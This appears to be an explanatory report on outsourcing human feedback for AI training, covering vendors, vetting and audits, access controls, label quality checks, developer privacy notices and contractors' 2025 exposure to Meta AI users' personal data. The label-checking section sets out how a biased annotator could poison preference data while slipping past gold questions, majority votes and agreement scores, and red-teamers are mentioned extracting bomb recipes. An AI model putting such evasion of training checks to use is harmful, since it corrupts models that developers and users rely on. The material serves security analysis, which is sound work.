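# Outside Contractors in AI Training: Security and Safety Gaps in Human Feedback Work

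## How human feedback work reaches outside contractors

Human feedback is the ratings, comparisons, corrections and sample answers that people produce to train or test an AI model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. This makes it fluent but does not teach it to do what users ask, so developers use human feedback to teach it that. Much of this work goes to annotators outside the developer, who usually find it through annotation vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Sama, which recruit and manage them for AI developers.

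An outside annotator may read a user's conversation with a chatbot, see instructions that reveal how the developer wants its model to behave, and supply the judgements the model learns from.

### From the developer to the annotator's screen

The material used in human feedback work can be a real person's conversation with a chatbot, or a prompt that an annotator writes on request because the developer wants a kind of question its users have not asked.

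Someone first has to select the conversation from the developer's logs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company took prompts that customers had typed into its Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a recurring notice told them that OpenAI could use their data for training. It removed near-duplicates and kept at most 200 prompts per user. It also filtered the training prompts for personal data (information that identifies a person or links to one). The stated reason was to stop the model from learning sensitive customer details. Keeping personal data from contractors is a separate aim, and it depends on redacting the data (removing or masking it) before an annotator opens the file.

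Contractors, rather than users, write some of the prompts used in training. OpenAI needed such prompts at the start because people seldom typed plain instructions into the older GPT-3. It asked its contractors to invent tasks, write instructions with several worked examples, and write prompts based on the uses that customers had listed when they applied for access. The practice continues on a larger scale. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a translated magazine feature, describes a Mercor project joined by a former content marketer, who is given the pseudonym Katya. Several hundred people there were writing questions that a user might ask, along with an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of the criteria such an answer meets, and a single task took hours.

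Next, the developer or the vendor loads the material into a labelling tool and attaches instructions. In OpenAI's tool, an annotator scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked yes-or-no boxes, such as whether the answer gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. The instructions shape the result as much as the annotator does. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training data collection, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. Anyone who has such instructions can learn something about the developer's priorities that would interest a competitor.

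Annotators often have to compete for tasks. *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026), a WIRED essay by Ruth Fowler, a television writer who took up annotation in 2025, describes how a technical fault shut a group of annotators out of one project for a day. By the time they got in, faster colleagues had finished every task. Her first job had been to read conversations between users and a major chatbot. Users had asked it whether their feelings were justified, or "Am I lovable?" She graded each of the chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 against a long guideline and typed a justification, preferably in the guideline's words. She wondered whether the users knew they had agreed to share this. Katya's second Mercor project was similar, with chats that seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

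An annotator can't always tell whether a prompt came from a user or is synthetic. A worker at GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates answers for Google's Gemini, received both kinds, each with two sample answers, according to a Guardian report reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*. Another rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes to 15 per task, for answers of around 500 words each.

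### Review, delivery and training

Reviewers then check the work. On a video project that Fowler joined in 2026, unseen reviewers graded annotators from 1 to 5, and managers threatened to remove those with persistently low scores. Some corrections were as small as changing "t-shirt" to "a t-shirt". Managers promoted annotators with good scores to reviewer, but one person who had done both jobs said the promotion came without a raise.

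This sort of review is limited by how often honest annotators disagree. OpenAI found early on that its screened contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and that a second group from the same vendors, which it had not screened, agreed on about 77%. A vendor therefore can't treat one odd label as proof of carelessness or bad faith. Working conditions add to the noise. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

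After the vendor delivers the finished batch, the developer may run its own test on it. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an account of the Chinese and American data trade, reports that model developers now compare training runs with and without a supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data proves to be very poor.

The next step depends on the type of feedback. The simplest type is the sample answer, where an annotator writes a good reply to a prompt. The developer then trains the model to produce similar replies, a step called fine-tuning. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts this way, and contractors wrote most of them.

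Writing good answers is slow, and people find it easier to say which of two answers is better. A record of that choice is a preference label. OpenAI showed its contractors four to nine answers at a time and asked them to rank every answer, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. This stage used about 33,000 prompts, four in five of them from customers.

The developer uses preference labels to train a separate reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts the reward model so that the answers annotators preferred tend to score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI also penalised the main model for drifting too far from its starting point, because it could otherwise learn to give answers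 that score well without being good.

In that last stage, which OpenAI ran on about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored all the answers in place of human annotators. Small groups of annotators therefore have a large influence, because a label given on one prompt affects the scoring of thousands of answers that the annotator never sees. The training improved quality so much that OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times bigger.

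### From forty contractors to expert marketplaces

OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, for which OpenAI wanted an average score of 6 out of 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify offensive speech. These tasks measured candidates' judgement, which is different from vetting them before granting access. Of the 19 contractors who answered a later survey, about a fifth were Filipino, another fifth were Bangladeshi, and 17% were American. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly these contractors and the researchers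 who instructed them.

By 2026 the typical recruit on a well-paid project has a profession. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, mention lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who grade models' answers. Developers hire them partly because chatbots trained on general ratings became good at sounding clever but remained unreliable, as the feature about Katya explains. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. The long lists of criteria that developers pay professionals to write are meant to provide comparable tests for other fields. Terms of employment have not improved with the credentials. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, notes that gig-style conditions are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

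Vendors now also sell environments for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps using software. An environment is a mock workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program, with a task and an automatic checker that decides whether the agent completed it. 硅星人Pro describes demand moving from labels to environments and recordings of real people at work. A record of one user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a complete recording of a work task for about 10,000 yuan. 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* that in July 2026 Mercor announced its purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that designs environments. Mistakes in environments have wider effects than mistakes in labels, because a faulty checker misjudges every attempt at its task, whereas a faulty preference label is one among many thousands. Such faults are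 fairly common. A check of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test that OpenAI has stopped using, found substantive flaws in 59.4% of them.

AI models write some of the feedback. A developer can ask a model which of two answers better fits a set of written principles, and use its choice in place of an annotator's preference label. A model can also apply one professional's list of criteria to any number of new answers. People still supply judgement, but earlier and in fewer places. Mercor now spends three times as much on inference, the running of AI models, as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Some workers also use AI to produce feedback without being asked to. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found that Brazilian workers on a fact-checking project for Meta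 had about 90 seconds per post and often used ChatGPT to classify it.

### The chain of companies

One or more companies may stand between a developer and an annotator. Katya answered an advertisement from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles, which sent her to Mercor. Mercor put her to work for a developer that her managers called only "the client". Scale AI reaches many of its annotators through a subsidiary platform, Outlier. In Fowler's account, one large project drew several thousand annotators from multiple platforms at once, so several vendors can hold one developer's material simultaneously.

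Three business models dominate, though some companies mix them. Open crowd platforms such as Appen, OneForma and Clickworker let people sign up online and generally pay by the piece; Appen paid the fact-checkers Dias interviewed about ten US cents a post. Managed sites employ staff who work in offices under supervisors, and Sama, which operates in Kenya, is the best-known example. Expert marketplaces such as Mercor and Handshake match people who have particular qualifications with projects that pay by the hour, and treat them as independent contractors, a status disputed in several lawsuits against Mercor. For security, a managed site can control the room and the computer, while a platform whose annotators work from home on their own laptops has to rely on software and contracts.

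Vendors and developers both tend to keep their relationships secret. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* lists Outlier projects with names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, whose workers sign confidentiality agreements and are not allowed even to discuss who the client might be. Developers seldom publish their lists of vendors. The Dutch research group SOMO, whose findings Dias reports, identified at least 30 data work platforms behind Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, with 18 supplying Amazon alone. Confidentiality protects the developer's plans, but it also means that an annotator who finds a user's home address in a task, and does not know whose chatbot the user was talking to, can report it only to the vendor.

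### How large the business is

Workforce figures come mostly from the vendors, who count different things. Mercor claims more than five million experts in its network, but about 30,000 professionals work on its platform in a given week. Scale AI advertises over 700,000 people with degrees, while Outlier's manager said tens of thousands of contributors earned money in a year. The World Bank's often-quoted estimate of 154 to 435 million workers covers all online gig work, of which AI training is a small part.

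Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Sacra's *Mercor* puts the company's annualised revenue at $3 billion by the end of October, before Mercor pays its contractors. That makes the common estimate of the whole market for data collection and labelling, $4.89 billion in 2025, look too low. Pin, a recruiting-software company, cites that figure, but it comes from a forecast that Grand View Research published in November 2024. *Data Annotator Recruiting for AI Labs* repeats an estimate that each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on human data, but the estimate comes from micro1, a vendor with an interest in a high figure.

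Vendors gain and lose clients, so the client lists below reflect only one point in time. In 2024, Google ended a contract with Appen worth about $82.8 million a year, according to Pin's survey of vendors. Careerflow's *Who Leads the Human Data Market?* reports that Anthropic spreads its orders across more than a dozen environment companies, while OpenAI is building its own data team.

| Vendor | Reported clients | Indication of size | Source |
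|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere (March 2025) | Valued at over $29 billion in 2025 | AlgorithmWatch; 硅星人Pro |
| Surge AI | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft | $1.2 billion revenue in 2024, with 130 full-time employees | Pin |
| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 | 茄子 |
| Handshake | OpenAI | Nearly $1 billion annualised revenue from AI training | Careerflow; Hornstein and Weinberg |
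| Appen | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia | More than 30,000 contractors | Dias; Pin |

### Why developers outsource

Demand for annotators is large and changes quickly. A developer may want several thousand people for a month and none the month after, and a vendor can supply them without the developer hiring or dismissing anyone. Fowler's first project was supposed to last two months but ended without notice one morning after two weeks. Annotators bear much of the cost of this flexibility. In the union survey, 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

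Outside vendors give developers access to languages and expertise that are harder to get any other way. Contrary Research credits Surge AI with work in over 70 languages, and few developers would keep native speakers of all of them on staff, let alone specialists such as tax lawyers and cardiologists in each. Price is another reason to use contractors. The median wage in the union survey was $15 an hour, and Dias gives an average of under $2 in Brazil. Mercor reports an average of $105 on its own platform, though in November 2025 it closed a project that paid thousands of people $21 an hour and rehired them on an identical one at $16. Big developers keep contracts with several vendors at once, which lets them compare offers.

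The vendor's cut limits the saving. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. For a developer that buys as much of this work as OpenAI does, the remaining third is enough to make an in-house team worth considering, and Careerflow says this is why OpenAI has invested in one.

### The access layer

A developer's access layer is made up of the outside vendors, platforms and workers that can see its data, use its models or change its training data. The layer is better defined by what passes through it than by any list of companies.

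The data that developers send to outside vendors includes users' conversations, answers from models that may not yet be public, and the guidelines and criteria that show what a developer is training for. These vendors often work for rival developers as well. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* summarises a Reuters report that Google planned to leave Scale AI when Meta bought a large stake in it in 2025, because competing developers feared that strategic and technical information would leak. Vendors also have customers abroad. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

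Contractors send the developer labels, sample answers, criteria and automatic checkers. The danger here is to the model. Because the developer trains on this material, someone who wanted to change the model's behaviour would not need to break into the developer's systems.

Contractors also receive credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system. For her first contract, Fowler had to install several apps and join Slack channels, shared databases and a payment portal. Some annotators also get direct access to a model so they can attack it. Fowler has coaxed chatbots into giving bomb recipes as part of a red team, a group that tests a model's safeguards by trying to defeat them. Projects are short, and each new one can mean another set of accounts for someone to open and later close. In an extract from her essay on Longreads (2026), Fowler counts seven projects on four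 platforms between February and April 2026.

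## Vetting and access controls that labs and vendors use

A developer that outsources human feedback has to trust the vendor, the workers it recruits and the computers they use. The usual checks cover these in that order, followed by separate quality checks on the labels. Most public evidence about these checks comes from the companies' own policies, so it is easier to find out what a company requires than whether anyone complies.

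### Checking the vendor

A developer's security staff usually begin vetting a vendor with a security questionnaire about encryption, passwords, staff screening, subcontractors and past breaches. Some customers write their own questions, while others use a standard form such as the Cloud Security Alliance's, which has more than 250 questions. Because the vendor is answering questions about itself, a careful customer asks for evidence to support the most important answers.

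That evidence is often a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, so a vendor that handles users' conversations can have a SOC 2 report that doesn't cover privacy.

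SOC 2 reports come in two types. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three months to a year. For instance, the auditor might check how quickly the company closed the accounts of a sample of people who left. The auditor lists any failures but can still give a favourable opinion overall. There is no pass mark, so a SOC 2 badge on a vendor's website is much less informative than the report, which vendors normally show only to customers and prospective customers under a confidentiality agreement.

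ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company decides which parts of its business to include, assesses their risks and chooses controls to deal with them. It compares its choices with a reference list of 93 controls, which includes background screening and supplier security, and has to justify any it leaves out. An outside body then certifies the management system, normally for three years with yearly check-ups. The certificate shows that the company has a working process for finding and treating risks, but not that a particular labelling tool is secure.

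Both audits depend heavily on scope. A vendor can certify its head office and main platform but not a subsidiary that recruits annotators. In a SOC 2 report, it can also leave out the controls of companies it relies on, provided it discloses this. An auditor may confirm that every annotator has a separate login without checking whether the person using it is the one who applied. Neither audit establishes whether annotators' judgements are sincere. The SOC 2 category of processing integrity concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, which a system can do even when the preference label it records is dishonest.

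Contracts cover some of what audits miss. They typically limit the vendor to using the data for the agreed work, set a deadline for reporting breaches, require the vendor to return or delete material afterwards, and extend the same duties to subcontractors. Data protection law requires some of these terms. Many contracts also give the customer a right to audit, but vendors often ask customers to accept the latest SOC 2 report instead of a visit, and that report covers only what the vendor chose to include.

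OpenAI publishes some of the terms it imposes on suppliers. In its data processing terms, it requires them to protect data in a way appropriate to the risks and, at a minimum, to follow its separate supplier security measures. Those measures include central management of every laptop, phone and server that processes OpenAI's data. This is fairly easy in a managed office, but an open crowd platform would have to install management software on thousands of workers' own machines or find a way to keep the data off them.

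A newer document, OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026), applies to subcontractors that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf. They must protect every system, person and process that touches confidential data. OpenAI's November 2024 security terms for business customers list written contracts and vendor security assessments among the company's measures for managing outside companies. The terms do not include any vendor's assessment results.

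The 2025 frontier safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which explained how each company would manage severe risks from its most capable models, treated security mainly as protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. For models that needed its stronger security standard, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also required the company to document how it would meet that standard in a partner's environment. This requirement suits cloud providers that host the weights better than annotation vendors, which usually don't hold them.

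### Checking the worker

Vendors normally start by testing whether applicants can do the work. The test might be a sample task, a language test or an interview about the applicant's profession. OpenAI used a skills test to screen labelers for InstructGPT. These tests are a poor measure of honesty, and applicants can get help with any test they take at home.

Vendors then check the applicant's identity. The applicant typically uploads a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. Some systems also require the applicant to turn their head, which makes it harder to fool the check with a photograph. If the vendor checks identity only at sign-up, an approved annotator can later hand the account to someone else. Outlier's identity checks and tracking are meant to address this weakness.

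A background check may cover criminal records, past employers, qualifications and sanctions lists. Access to criminal records varies widely by country, and some employers will confirm only dates of employment. A check that takes a week makes sense for an employee who will stay for years, but Fowler's first project lasted only two weeks. A clean record is also weak evidence that someone is trustworthy if they have never had access to anything worth selling.

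OpenAI expects suppliers to run their own background and identity checks. It can also choose to check a supplier's personnel itself, including extra screening for those who work remotely, and the supplier must promptly provide the information it needs. OpenAI also restricts where supplier personnel can be located. The limits cover places under US sanctions, places the State Department tells Americans not to visit, and regions with active armed conflict. How many annotators these rules cover depends on who counts as a supplier's personnel. On an expert marketplace, a rule that applied only to employees would miss nearly everyone who reads the data.

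Annotators sign a confidentiality agreement before starting. It gives the vendor grounds to remove or sue someone who leaks, and probably deters people with a professional reputation to protect. It is less of a deterrent to an annotator who earns under $2 an hour in another country, where a lawsuit would cost the vendor far more than it could recover.

### Controlling the session

After approving an annotator, the vendor can limit what that person sees. The simplest measure is to give projects code names, which stop an annotator's CV or a stray remark from revealing a client's plans. However, an annotator who works with a chatbot all day may well recognise it by its style.

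Setting permissions for each project gives more protection. An annotator's account should open only the current project, and the vendor should remove that access when the project ends. This is simple inside a labelling tool, but Fowler's first contract also involved Slack channels and shared databases, each with its own list of members. If a vendor removes someone from the tool but forgets the shared folder, the former worker may still be able to read the guidelines.

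Many labelling tools run entirely in a browser. They store conversations on a server and can block downloads and copying, but the text still reaches the annotator's computer for display. With a remote desktop, the annotator works on a computer in a data centre and receives only an image of its screen, while the vendor disables the clipboard and file transfers. Malicious software on the annotator's laptop then can't search the project's files, but it can still record the screen or the password that opens the session.

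Neither arrangement stops an annotator from photographing the screen with a phone, which is one reason to do sensitive work in secured offices. But offices are expensive, and they are hard to use with a network of specialists, such as cardiologists and tax lawyers, who each work a few evenings a week.

Access logs record who opened which item and when. A vendor can use them to spot an annotator who opens a thousand conversations but labels only ten, or to identify who opened a document that later leaked. Logs are much less useful against someone who works at a normal pace and copies out one conversation by hand. They also help only if someone examines them, and when several vendors work on one project, each may hold only part of the record.

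### Checking the labels

The four standard quality checks come from older crowdsourcing work, such as labelling photographs. They are good at catching people who click at random to get paid sooner, which was the main worry in that work.

One control is the gold question, a task with a known answer that the vendor mixes in with the rest. Suppose that 5% of tasks are gold and each asks which of two answers is better. An annotator who clicks at random through 2,000 tasks will see about 100 gold questions and get around 50 wrong, and the vendor will notice long before the annotator finishes.

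Suppose an annotator works honestly except when a particular company comes up, which happens in one task in 200. In 2,000 tasks, the annotator would give ten false labels, and on average only 0.5 of them would fall on gold questions. Even this overstates the vendor's chance of catching the annotator, because gold questions need clear answers, and someone who wants to favour a company can label the clear cases honestly and bias only the close ones.

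Vendors also give the same item to several annotators and take the majority view. If three people each choose the better answer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If one of them is dishonest and always votes for the worse answer, the majority is right only when both others are, which happens 64% of the time. With two such annotators, it is never right. Each extra opinion costs money, so a developer paying specialists $100 an hour has a strong reason to buy only one.

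To measure how consistent annotators are, vendors calculate agreement scores. Raw agreement can look better than it is, since two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common score, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed 73% of the time. If chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, their kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46. At that level of agreement, a few dishonest labels could easily go unnoticed.

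High agreement can also be misleading. Annotators who paste their tasks into the same chatbot will tend to agree because they are all submitting the chatbot's answers. A vendor that looks only at agreement scores might reward them for it.

The fourth check is tiered review, in which a reviewer checks annotators' work and sometimes a third person checks the reviewer's. This suits long answers and lists of criteria, which have no single correct version to use as a gold question. But reviewers tend to look for the problems that the guidelines mention. A reviewer who corrects small grammar mistakes may have no way to notice that one annotator has preferred slightly less secure code over several weeks. Reviewers who began as annotators may also have passed the same background checks as the people they review, even though they can see more of the project.

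A vendor could look for deliberately skewed labels by comparing each annotator's choices on particular topics with everyone else's. This requires having many items labeled by several annotators and some idea of which topics to watch. Ordinary quality scores average over all topics, so they can catch careless annotators but can miss someone who labels carefully nearly all the time and skews only a few labels.

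### What developers tell their users

All four of the big developers considered here acknowledge that people may read some conversations. They differ in how clearly they include outsiders.

OpenAI says that a limited number of its authorised staff, as well as service providers, may see users' content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide customer support, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models, unless the user has opted out of that last use. It also says it may send "select portions of content" to outside providers for data annotation. OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to user content and requires authorised personnel to have security and privacy training first.

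Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns people not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and says the reviewers include trained staff of Google's service providers. Reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google says it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to these providers.

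It is less clear whether Anthropic gives outside contractors access to users' chats. Anthropic says in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that only "a small number of personnel involved in model training" have access to chats that users allow it to use. It separates the chats from the user's ID before any review and says it will filter or obscure sensitive data. In a separate notice on model training, Anthropic says that human reviewers evaluate several answers to a prompt, and that it may disclose personal data to service providers for purposes such as research, auditing and data processing. It doesn't say whether those reviewers work for outside vendors, or whether "personnel" includes contractors. The vendors that reportedly work for Anthropic could be rating answers to prompts that annotators wrote themselves, which wouldn't require Anthropic to share users'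 conversations.

Meta's wording varies by product and country. For users in India, Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) says that "vetted, trained vendors and select employees" review stored voice recordings. The US version, effective the same day, calls them "vetted and trained personnel" and omits the word "vendors". Meta (2025) uses the same phrase in its notice for Quest headsets and says that reviewers may see transcripts as well as hear recordings. In all three notices, Meta promises that reviewers use monitored systems that show them only what the task requires, and that the speaker's pitch is changed in the recordings. A question-and-answer sheet on the glasses, hosted by the retailer Sunglass Hut, acknowledges more plainly that contractors sometimes review content people share with Meta AI, after filtering intended to keep identifying information out.

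Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows manual review for the company's services in general, and it lists people's exchanges with Meta's AI among the material used to improve that AI. Meta mentions human ratings on its training data page but doesn't say who gives them.

The developers also differ in how long they keep reviewed material and what they collect when a user rates an answer. Anthropic covers these points in *How long do you store my data?* and *Is my data used for model training?*, and OpenAI explains its use of ratings in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Meta's clearest statement on feedback is about customers' chats with businesses that use its AI. It says it may use both the feedback and the messages (Meta, 2025).

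| Developer | How long it keeps the material | What happens when a user rates an answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | States no fixed period for chats used in training; deletes cleared chats within 30 days, with exceptions for de-identified chats and for security or legal needs | May train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training |
| Google | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats, even if the user deletes their activity | If the user has turned off saved activity, collects the feedback and up to 24 hours of recent chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps |
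| Anthropic | Up to 5 years, de-identified, for chats the user allows it to train on | Stores the entire conversation for up to 5 years and may train on it |
| Meta | Up to 1 year for stored voice recordings and transcripts from glasses and headsets; otherwise decides case by case | May use feedback and messages from business chats to improve its AI |

A person who has opted out of training could easily press the thumbs-down button without realising how much data it sends. A complaint to Google about a recipe from Gemini could include an unrelated document the user uploaded that morning. Anthropic also collects the whole conversation, but excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied it into the chat. Business accounts don't share feedback by default. On its developer platform, OpenAI collects feedback from an organisation's members only if the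 account owner turns sharing on. A thumbs-down can then share the conversation up to that point, including files.

Deleting a chat may not remove it from the data a company has already reviewed or begun training on. Google keeps reviewed chats after the user deletes them, because it has already disconnected them from the user's account. Anthropic says it won't use a deleted chat to train future models, but the chat stays in any training run already under way.

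Separating a chat from the user's account also gives only limited protection, because any name, employer or phone number the user typed stays in the text unless someone redacts it. OpenAI says it reduces personal information in its training datasets before it trains on them, but that doesn't specify what annotators see before that step. According to Fortune (2025), contractors said that unredacted personal data was more common on Meta's projects than on similar work for other clients.

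### Promises without results

OpenAI's supplier terms are public, as are the retention periods that Google and Anthropic have set. Publishing the terms doesn't show that vendors meet them. Meta's monitored systems, OpenAI's logs and Google's removal of account details are all plausible, and the companies would have good reasons to use them, but the public has only the companies' word that these measures work as described.

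In these policies and help pages, the four developers report little about the outcomes of their controls. They don't give the number of outside people who read conversations, the share of annotators who fail a background check, or how often a log has led to someone's removal. They also don't name the annotation vendors that receive chats or publish the results of vendor audits. Meta says a committee of independent directors meets at least quarterly to oversee privacy, but the briefings are internal.

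Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A detailed audit report could help an attacker find weaknesses, and vendors don't want rivals to see their failures. Rejection rates would also be hard to interpret alone, since a vendor that rejects 10% of applicants might have strict checks or many unsuitable applicants. But a developer could publish the share of its annotators who passed an identity check in the past year, or the median time its vendors took to close a departed worker's accounts, without helping an attacker much.

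## Meta AI conversations read by contractors, 2025

Developers publish little about what annotators see, so much of the evidence comes from the annotators themselves. On August 6, 2025, Business Insider published interviews with four people who had reviewed users' conversations with Meta AI, the chatbot built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They found the work through Scale AI's Outlier platform and Alignerr, which belongs to the data-labelling company Labelbox.

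Contractors read real chats and judged the chatbot's replies. Shibu (2025) reports in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* that the contractors repeatedly saw users' names, phone numbers, email addresses, gender and hobbies. Two of them saw selfies that users in the US and India had sent to the chatbot. Smith (2025) reports in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that some users also sent explicit photos. People flirted with the chatbot or told it about their problems and about other people in their lives, who may never have used Meta AI.

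Outlier's use of real chats was already public. In February 2025, Nieman Lab described the work of Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California who rated real but "anonymized" chat histories from products like Meta AI and ChatGPT, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour. The four contractors' accounts suggest that anonymized chats can still contain a good deal of personal information. One sexually explicit chat contained enough detail for a journalist to find the user's Facebook profile within minutes, according to The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*.

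### What users typed and what Meta supplied

Users typed much of this personal data themselves, although Meta's privacy policy warns them not to. But on some projects, Meta also placed personal details next to the chat. Business Insider saw documents showing that these could include the user's name, location and hobbies. The Hans India names two of the projects, Omni and PQPE. Omni was meant to increase engagement in AI Studio, Meta's service for creating custom chatbots. PQPE was meant to make the chatbot tailor its answers to a user's earlier conversations or social media profile.

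Better filtering could remove a phone number that a user typed, but it wouldn't help when the developer adds the user's details on purpose. Annotators do need some of those details, since they can't judge whether a suggested weekend trip suits someone without knowing what that person enjoys. But they don't need the person's name, which could be replaced with a random label.

Meta told Smith that it has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see, and instructs them on how to handle any personal information they come across. It said contractors on personalisation projects may see "certain personal information" in line with its published policies, and that it will act against anyone who misuses that information. Meta therefore confirmed that it sometimes shows contractors personal data intentionally. In the statements quoted, Meta didn't dispute the workers' descriptions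 or say how many users' chats were involved. The Fortune, Entrepreneur and Hans India articles include no reply from Scale AI or Alignerr, so it is unclear whether the vendors did any filtering of their own.

OpenAI also gives some contractors background on users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts and rate possible answers. Their dashboard hides the username but sometimes shows a "user memories summary" of what the person has used ChatGPT for, which can include where they may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

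### How far four accounts go

Four accounts, along with the documents and the journalist's search, are good evidence that some contractors could read chats from identifiable people, but much weaker evidence of how often this happened. A large project can have thousands of annotators, and those who talk to a reporter about privacy may have seen more worrying cases than their colleagues did. The claim that Meta's projects exposed more personal data than other clients' projects comes from only two of the four contractors, who probably saw a small part of each client's work.

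The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, links to about a dozen articles, but the ones in Fortune, Entrepreneur and The Hans India all rely on the same four interviews. The entry's AI-generated summary nevertheless presents inadequate safeguards as a fact.

One worker estimated that 60 to 70% of the chats they reviewed contained personal data. Shibu reports this as more than half of the thousands of chats the worker read each week, and The Hans India as nearly 70%. The number depends heavily on what the worker counted as personal data. A first name and a full address both qualify, but they carry very different risks. The number also depends on the project. If Meta attached a name to every chat in a project, the rate there would be 100%, whatever users typed.

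Research on ChatGPT makes the estimate plausible under a broad definition of personal information. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of about 1.24 million user messages. If each message independently had that chance, about 72% of three-message chats would contain personal information (1 − 0.655³). The real figure is probably lower, because messages with personal information tend to come from the same chats.

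A stricter count of chats containing personal data can give a much lower figure. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) reports that a detector flagged about 30,000 (59%) of 50,496 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser extension. A manual check of 200 found personal data in only 106. If those 200 were typical of the flagged chats, the true share was closer to 31%.

Meta's users may reveal more personal information than ChatGPT's, since the contractors said many of them treated the chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants revealed it in more than 35% of turns when they used the chatbot as a companion, compared with 18 to 20% as an adviser or assistant. So the worker's estimate could be right for the chats they saw, but can't be extended to Meta AI as a whole.

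### How redaction works

Meta's statements don't explain how it removes personal data from chats. Developers generally have a few methods to choose from, and often combine them.

Pattern matching uses rules that describe an item's format. An email address, for example, is a string of characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name. These rules are fast and work well for items with a fixed format, such as card numbers. They miss phone numbers written out in words, and they can't recognise unfamiliar names, because names have no fixed format.

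Entity recognition is meant to find names. Developers train a model on text in which people, places and organisations are already marked, and the model learns to spot new ones from the surrounding words. For example, it can learn that "Rose" is probably a person in "Rose rang me" and a flower in "a rose bush". Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used free tool, combines entity recognition with pattern matching.

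*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four designs built from these methods. All four also use information the system already has. For example, if the account belongs to Ellen Marsh, the software can remove her name wherever it appears. This doesn't help with the names of her sister or her doctor, which the company doesn't have.

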